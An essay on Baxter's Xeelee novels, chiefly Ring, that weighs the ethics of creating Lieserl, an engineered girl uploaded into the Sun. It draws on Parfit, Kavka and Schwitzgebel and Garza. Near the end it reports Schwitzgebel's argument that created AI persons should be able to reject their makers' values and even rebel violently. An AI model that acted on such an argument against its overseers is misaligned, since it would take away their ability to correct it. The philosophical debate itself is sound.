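People knew that the Xeelee had built the Ring, but they guessed wrongly what it was for. In the story "Blue Shift", as Brown (2018) recounts in *Hard Science, Dizzying Scope*, a human pilot investigates the Great Attractor and finds an enormous ring that the Xeelee have built. Baxter dates the story to AD 5406, more than seven thousand years before the war.

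The crew of the Great Northern begin to work out the truth from physical evidence. In a scene from chapter 25 of *Ring*, copied out by trim345, they suspect that a length of cosmic string is nearby. Mark, a crew member, points out that its gravity could affect dark matter. Uvarov suggests that somebody may have moved it there to harm the birds, and Mark replies that only the Xeelee could fight with such a weapon. In another exchange posted by trim345, Uvarov is unsurprised by humanity's "monumental misapprehension" and regards earlier human history as a series of "ludicrous, doomed enterprises".

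The mistake probably did not decide the larger war. The Xeelee had started building their escape route ten billion years before humans existed in any numbers, so human attacks did not drive them to it. According to Blackwell's synopsis of *Vacuum Diagrams*, they had even altered their own evolutionary history to try to defeat the birds, and that failed as well. Human allies would have been unlikely to do better. Humans suffered most from the error, because they lost their worlds in a war against the Xeelee, who had built the only way out.

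In the 1999 interview, Baxter summed up the series by saying that "humanity never figures out what's going on, and gets cosmically defeated". This is true of the humanity that fought the war, but a few individuals, including Lieserl and the crew of the Great Northern, do find out. In "Secret History", as Brown describes it, Paul, who has transcended his humanity, realises that the real struggle is between all baryonic life and the birds. By then it is far too late to use the knowledge to win.

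### Stapledon's scale

Critics often compare Baxter with Olaf Stapledon, the British philosopher and novelist whose *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species across two billion years. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds something of Stapledon's "cosmological chilliness" in the gradual discovery that humans are peripheral to the war. Clute places Baxter in a line of British writers from Wells through Stapledon to Arthur C. Clarke, and notes Baxter's pessimism about humanity's chances of triumph. When a reader of Brown's article described the Xeelee books as what might result "if Olaf Stapledon and Doc Smith had a baby", Brown agreed. The comparison with Smith, who wrote exuberant American space adventures, suits books in which aliens throw galaxies at one another.

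Baxter's work also has a documented link with Stapledon. In a tribute on his website, Baxter recalls that in 2001 Clarke sent him part of a letter that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had written to Stapledon in 1945. Haldane argued that a final utopia must "somehow redeem the past". The phrase haunted Clarke, who asked Baxter whether it gave him any ideas. It led to Baxter's novel *Transcendent*.

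Some readers find that events on this scale make human action pointless. At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review* (2024) lists the main characters of *Ring* and concludes that "none of them matter", since people can do little but bear witness. It names *Last and First Men* as the novel's likely inspiration. Another of Brown's readers objects to the characters' incompetence, finding it tiresome by the tenth time that humanity ignores a threat or fails to meet it. Clute thinks this is deliberate, because Baxter is uncomfortable with the capable hero of much American science fiction, who can solve any problem with enough skill.

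*Ring* is a poor example of universal incompetence, since everyone aboard the Great Northern survives because of Spinner-of-Rope's skill as a pilot. At Boundary's Edge allows for this too, adding that although nobody can save the universe, there may be a way to escape its limits. The objection holds if an action matters only when it changes the fate of the universe. By that standard the Xeelee do not matter much either, since they fought for over thirteen billion years and lost. The people on the ship would die if they did not reach a younger universe, and the birds' victory does not make their escape matter any less to them.

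In the 1999 interview, Baxter answered that optimism and pessimism are "a question of timescale". Predicting that humanity will be extinct in five years is pessimistic. A forecast of five million years might sound optimistic, he said, until one remembers that the universe will last trillions of times longer. The Great Northern's voyage in *Ring* also lasts five million years, and people are still alive at the end of it.

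## Was it wrong to make Lieserl?

The photino birds may never have known that people existed, but Lieserl's makers planned her life in detail before she was born. The woman raising her explains the plan in chapter 1 of *Ring*, in the passage that trim345 copied out.

### A designed childhood

Lieserl lives in a group of friendly, sprawling buildings called the House, among people with jobs and lives of their own. A woman and a man named George bring her up, and the woman tells her that the House exists "to imprint you with humanity". Her makers designed her experiences, and even selected these two, so that her first few days would be as human as possible. Most of the household, especially the children, don't know that they are there for her benefit.

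According to Brown, Lieserl's consciousness is to serve as a template for a new kind of being that can survive in the Sun and gather data for researchers. Instruments can gather data too, and her makers' reasons for wanting a human mind are easier to guess than to document. A human observer might notice something nobody had thought to look for, and would also have a reason to care whether the Sun lasted.

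Lieserl is afraid. The future seems to her like a black wall, and she feels like a counter on an immense snakes-and-ladders board. The comparison is apt, because players of snakes and ladders have no choice about their moves. When the woman falters over what will happen to Lieserl's body, the girl supplies the word: "Discarded?" The woman admits that the moment will seem like a death to Lieserl, but insists that it will be a metamorphosis in which she gains new powers and becomes the most conscious entity in the Solar System.

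Lieserl shares her name with the daughter Albert Einstein and Mileva Marić had in 1902, before they married. The child disappears from their letters the following year, and historians do not know whether she died or was adopted by another family. The letters were published in 1987, six years before Baxter's story appeared, so he very likely chose the name with that lost child in mind.

Baxter's Lieserl ages about a year every day, so her body would reach ninety in about three months. But she talks to people who live at ordinary speed, so she presumably does not get a year's worth of experience from each day. When she first looks like an adult, she has had about eighteen days to find out what she wants from life, compared with more than 6,500 for an ordinary eighteen-year-old. Friendship must be difficult too, since a playmate who was her age on Monday would be five years younger than her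 by Saturday.

### Human or machine?

Some summaries of *Ring* call Lieserl an AI. A bookseller's description on AbeBooks calls her a "modified human being", and Brown calls her an "artificially-born woman". In the House she has an engineered human body. In the Sun, her mind runs on the Interface's data stores. That makes her an upload, a mind that began in a living brain and continues on a machine, rather than a program written from scratch.

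The word "AI" can cover even the girl in the House. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, suggest that a biological system might sometimes count as AI if people designed it on engineering principles. They also argue that the label should not decide how anyone treats her. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Some possible AIs would have no such difference from people, so they would deserve the same consideration.

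Philosophers disagree about which differences are relevant. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness and suffering they cause, look for a capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Rights theorists look for something more like the ability to think about one's own future and take part in a moral community. Lieserl meets both standards in a single conversation, since she is frightened and asks what will happen to her.

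It is harder to say whether she survives the move into the probe. The woman says that Lieserl will be "transferred", but also that her awareness will be "reconstructed", and Brown's "template" suggests a pattern for making something new. When a computer moves a file from one disk to another, it writes a copy and deletes the original. If her makers did something similar, her survival depends on what a person is. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention, all of which a good enough copy would preserve. But if a person is a living animal, the girl died in the House, and somebody else woke in the Sun with memories of her childhood.

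Baxter treats the mind in the Sun as Lieserl, and the novel makes more sense that way. If she was instead a copy, her makers were answerable both to the Lieserl who died after a few weeks of life and to the copy, who never had a body.

### What her makers took from her

Making a child for a purpose is not always wrong. Farmers have had children partly to help with the work. In 2000 an American couple had a son, Adam Nash, after choosing an embryo whose tissue matched that of his sister Molly, who had a fatal blood disorder. Doctors treated her with blood from his umbilical cord. Adam lost nothing by it and grew up with a life of his own, though some people objected that his parents were using him. Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means allows this, because it forbids using someone while ignoring that person's own ends.

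Lieserl's makers leave her almost no room for goals of her own. Nobody can consent to being born, but they could have asked whether she was willing to be transferred into the Sun. In the scene from chapter 1, the woman tells her what will happen without asking. Her answer would have meant little anyway, because her makers gave her a body that will be old within weeks, and she would soon die if she refused the transfer.

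Lieserl's makers also belong to a society that can slow ageing with AntiSenescence treatment. The treatment might not have worked for her, but they went to great trouble to make her age faster.

### The mission as an excuse

Her makers had a serious reason for all this. According to the publisher's description of *Ring*, wormhole technology has revealed that the Sun will die in five million years, and Superet is paying for two projects to fight whatever is responsible. These are presumably Lieserl's probe and the Great Northern. If her work had even a small chance of saving everyone who would ever live in the Solar System, a utilitarian could accept a great deal of hardship for one person.

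But Lieserl's makers had five million years to prepare, and raising her at the normal rate would have taken only eighteen. They might have feared that the Sun would fail sooner than predicted, or that their funding would run out, but the woman mentions neither.

They could also have looked for a volunteer. An adult who had grown up normally would already have had the human childhood that the House was trying to imitate, and could have understood the risks and said yes or no. People aboard the Great Northern live on as Virtuals, so putting an adult's mind into a computer was probably possible. Perhaps no volunteer could have adapted to the Sun as well as a mind designed for it, but that would be a reason to try volunteers first.

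Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that an AI's creators avoid acting in ways that would be heinous under any reasonable moral theory with a substantial following. They accept that an exception might be necessary if every available choice were horrible. Superet doesn't qualify for that exception because it had plenty of time and many alternatives.

Lieserl found out what was ageing the Sun, but by the time the crew heard it from her, the star was past saving. This failure should not count heavily against her makers, who could not have known that even the Xeelee would lose to the birds. It was reasonable to send somebody to investigate, but the way they obtained that person is much harder to defend.

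### "She would not otherwise exist"

Her makers could also argue that Lieserl has nothing to complain about if her life was worth living, since she would not have existed without the mission.

Parfit called the difficulty behind this argument the non-identity problem. He imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now, although her youth will give the child a poor start. If she waited, she would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she has now can't say that waiting would have been better for him, because then he would never have been born. Many people still feel that she should wait, but it is hard to name anyone she wrongs by not waiting.

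In 1982 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case closer to Lieserl's. A slaveholder offers a couple $50,000 to have a child who will be his slave. They had not been planning a family, so the child would not exist without the deal. If the child's life, though restricted, is still worth living, the couple have not made the child worse off, yet the bargain is plainly wrong. Kavka, drawing on Kant, explains that it is wrong because the couple treat the creation of a person merely as a means to something else. His answer applies directly to Lieserl if her makers would have had no interest in her apart from the mission.

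The non-identity argument compares Lieserl's life with never having lived, so at most it can excuse the decision to create her. Once she exists, her makers' treatment of her can make her own life better or worse. They could have asked for her agreement, or tried to slow her ageing after she was born. The argument may not even cover the ageing she underwent from the start. If her makers applied that process to an embryo that could have developed normally, then the same girl could have had an ordinary childhood, and they took it from her.

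Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who create an AI with human-like moral status probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence. They compare the relationship to that between parent and child, or between a god and its creature. This fits ordinary judgements about families. A father who neglects his ten-year-old daughter cannot excuse himself by pointing out that she would not be alive without him, because his part in her existence is the reason he has to look after her.

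The comparison with parents shows why gratitude for existence cannot cancel what Lieserl's makers owed her afterwards. She might well be glad to have lived and still have a just complaint about the ageing and the lack of choice. But the comparison does not solve Parfit's puzzle, because someone could accept every parental duty and still think it permissible to create a child whose life would be hard but worthwhile.

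### Building in the wish

If her makers had designed Lieserl to want the mission, she might never have felt afraid. In their 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a machine in almost her position, called Sun Probe. It is conscious and intelligent because it has to revise its theories on the spot, and instructions from a distant controller would take minutes to arrive. Its first act is to dive into the Sun. Its designers have given it a passion for the work, and after three days it dissolves, ecstatic, in the convection layer, where Lieserl's Interface hangs. It knows where its desires came from and is glad to have them.

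Another philosopher, Steve Petersen, has defended creating willing servants, though not suicidal ones. He sees nothing wrong in making them if they enjoy serving and would still choose it after careful thought. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the example of a cow from Douglas Adams's comic science fiction that urges restaurant diners to eat it. The cow can think and talk as well as the diners, but it values its life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its designers for giving it such a mind without self-respect.

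Sun Probe troubles them less than the cow does. A human scientist might think an important discovery worth dying for, and they admit that there may be "something beautiful and fitting" about the probe, but they worry about how it got its wishes. They compare it with Second Probe, which robot parents raise lovingly and send to school. Second Probe starts with childish values, matures slowly and eventually chooses to become a solar scientist. It may end up identical to Sun Probe in everything but memory, and it dies just as happily, but its choice is more fully its own because it had the chance to want something else.

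Lieserl has parents and a childhood, like Second Probe, but her makers chose her mission before she was born, as Sun Probe's makers did. Unlike either machine, she dreads what is coming. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that an AI able to reflect on its values should have enough time and experience to reconsider them. A few weeks in a House designed around one outcome is hardly enough. Lieserl has plenty of time to think once she is in the Sun, but by then her choices are limited. She can steer the Interface through the star, but she isn't free to give up the mission.

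The House may even have been a gentler way of building in the wish to work for people, since Lieserl would be more willing to work for those she had been raised to love. Biologists call a similar process "imprinting" when a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees. All parents shape their children's values, and affection for other people is a good thing to teach, but the House is suspect because the people who designed its lessons stood to benefit from them.

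A stronger built-in wish would have made Lieserl's last days in the House happier. If her feelings were all that mattered, that would have been an improvement. But it would not have given her a choice, and it would have kept her from seeing that she had none. Her makers might then have mistaken her enthusiasm for consent.

Schwitzgebel (2025) takes a harder line in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*. He argues that self-respecting persons should be ready to reject other people's values, and even to rebel violently if the oppression is bad enough. Designing persons who delight in serving would be like creating a race of slaves, however happy. By this argument, Lieserl's fear counts in her makers' favor, because it shows they left her able to object. But they gave her no way to act on the objection, which is a separate wrong and a more painful one for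 her.

Giving a created mind freedom has drawbacks for its creator as well. Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that AIs free to form their own values would be less useful than obedient ones and might be more dangerous, and they suggest it might be wise never to make such beings. Asking Lieserl carried a smaller risk for Superet, who would have had to find somebody else if she had said no.

### Alone in the Sun

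Sun Probe's mission lasts three days, while Lieserl's lasts about five million years. If her body lived to ninety, she spent about 55,000 years in the Sun for every day she had spent in the House. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules on the treatment of prisoners prohibit solitary confinement for more than fifteen consecutive days. Lieserl is not a prisoner under punishment, and her reconstructed mind may bear isolation better than a human brain could. She also sleeps through a million years of it. Yet she longs to talk when the Great Northern returns, so her makers had not removed her need for company.

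They might have been able to remove that need. Removing it would have spared her a great deal, but it would also have been another case of altering the person to suit the job. Sending a companion would have been better, provided the companion had a choice. So would a reliable way for Lieserl to come home or to end her life if she could no longer bear it.

Nothing suggests that Lieserl's makers meant to abandon her. She outlived their civilisation. But Superet was planning for events five million years away, and no human institution has lasted a thousandth of that time without profound change. Its planners had good reason to expect that one day nobody would answer her. Parents who know they may die while their children are young arrange for a guardian. Her makers needed to plan for their own disappearance with the same care, but she was alone when the ship found her.

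Lieserl responds to the photino birds with surprising calm. They are destroying the place where she has lived for most of her existence, yet she considers their motives as a naturalist would. Her makers succeeded in creating the good observer they wanted, though her calm may also be partly due to the way Baxter writes people.

### How much the character can show

A Strange Horizons reviewer of *Ark*, one of Baxter's later novels, says that Baxter approaches societies as an engineer would, as complex systems under pressure that tend to run down. The reviewer connects this with his characterisation, and says that he has little faith in human institutions or exceptional individuals. A reader who commented on Brown's article calls the people who drive Baxter's plots, such as Michael Poole, "cardboard cutouts", but admires how Baxter shows the damage their ambitions do to less powerful people.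 Lieserl is a clear example of someone harmed in this way, because other people create her for their own great project.

Others are kinder about both works. A reviewer on Goodreads thinks Baxter made "more of a stab at character development" in *Ring*. Brown counts "Lieserl" among the most moving stories in *Vacuum Diagrams* and finds tragedy and transcendence in it "in equal measure". The praise makes sense, because Lieserl's childhood lets Baxter show a frightened girl asking someone she trusts what will happen to her, which he couldn't do by describing a star.

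The five million years that follow are much harder to imagine, and a more searching psychological novelist might have failed too. The plot still gives readers the facts they need to judge what Lieserl's makers did. Baxter needed someone in the Sun who could explain the birds when the Great Northern came home, so he had to keep her lucid however badly her makers had treated her. Her sanity at the end is therefore poor evidence that a human mind could endure such a life, and it doesn't excuse the people who imposed it on her.
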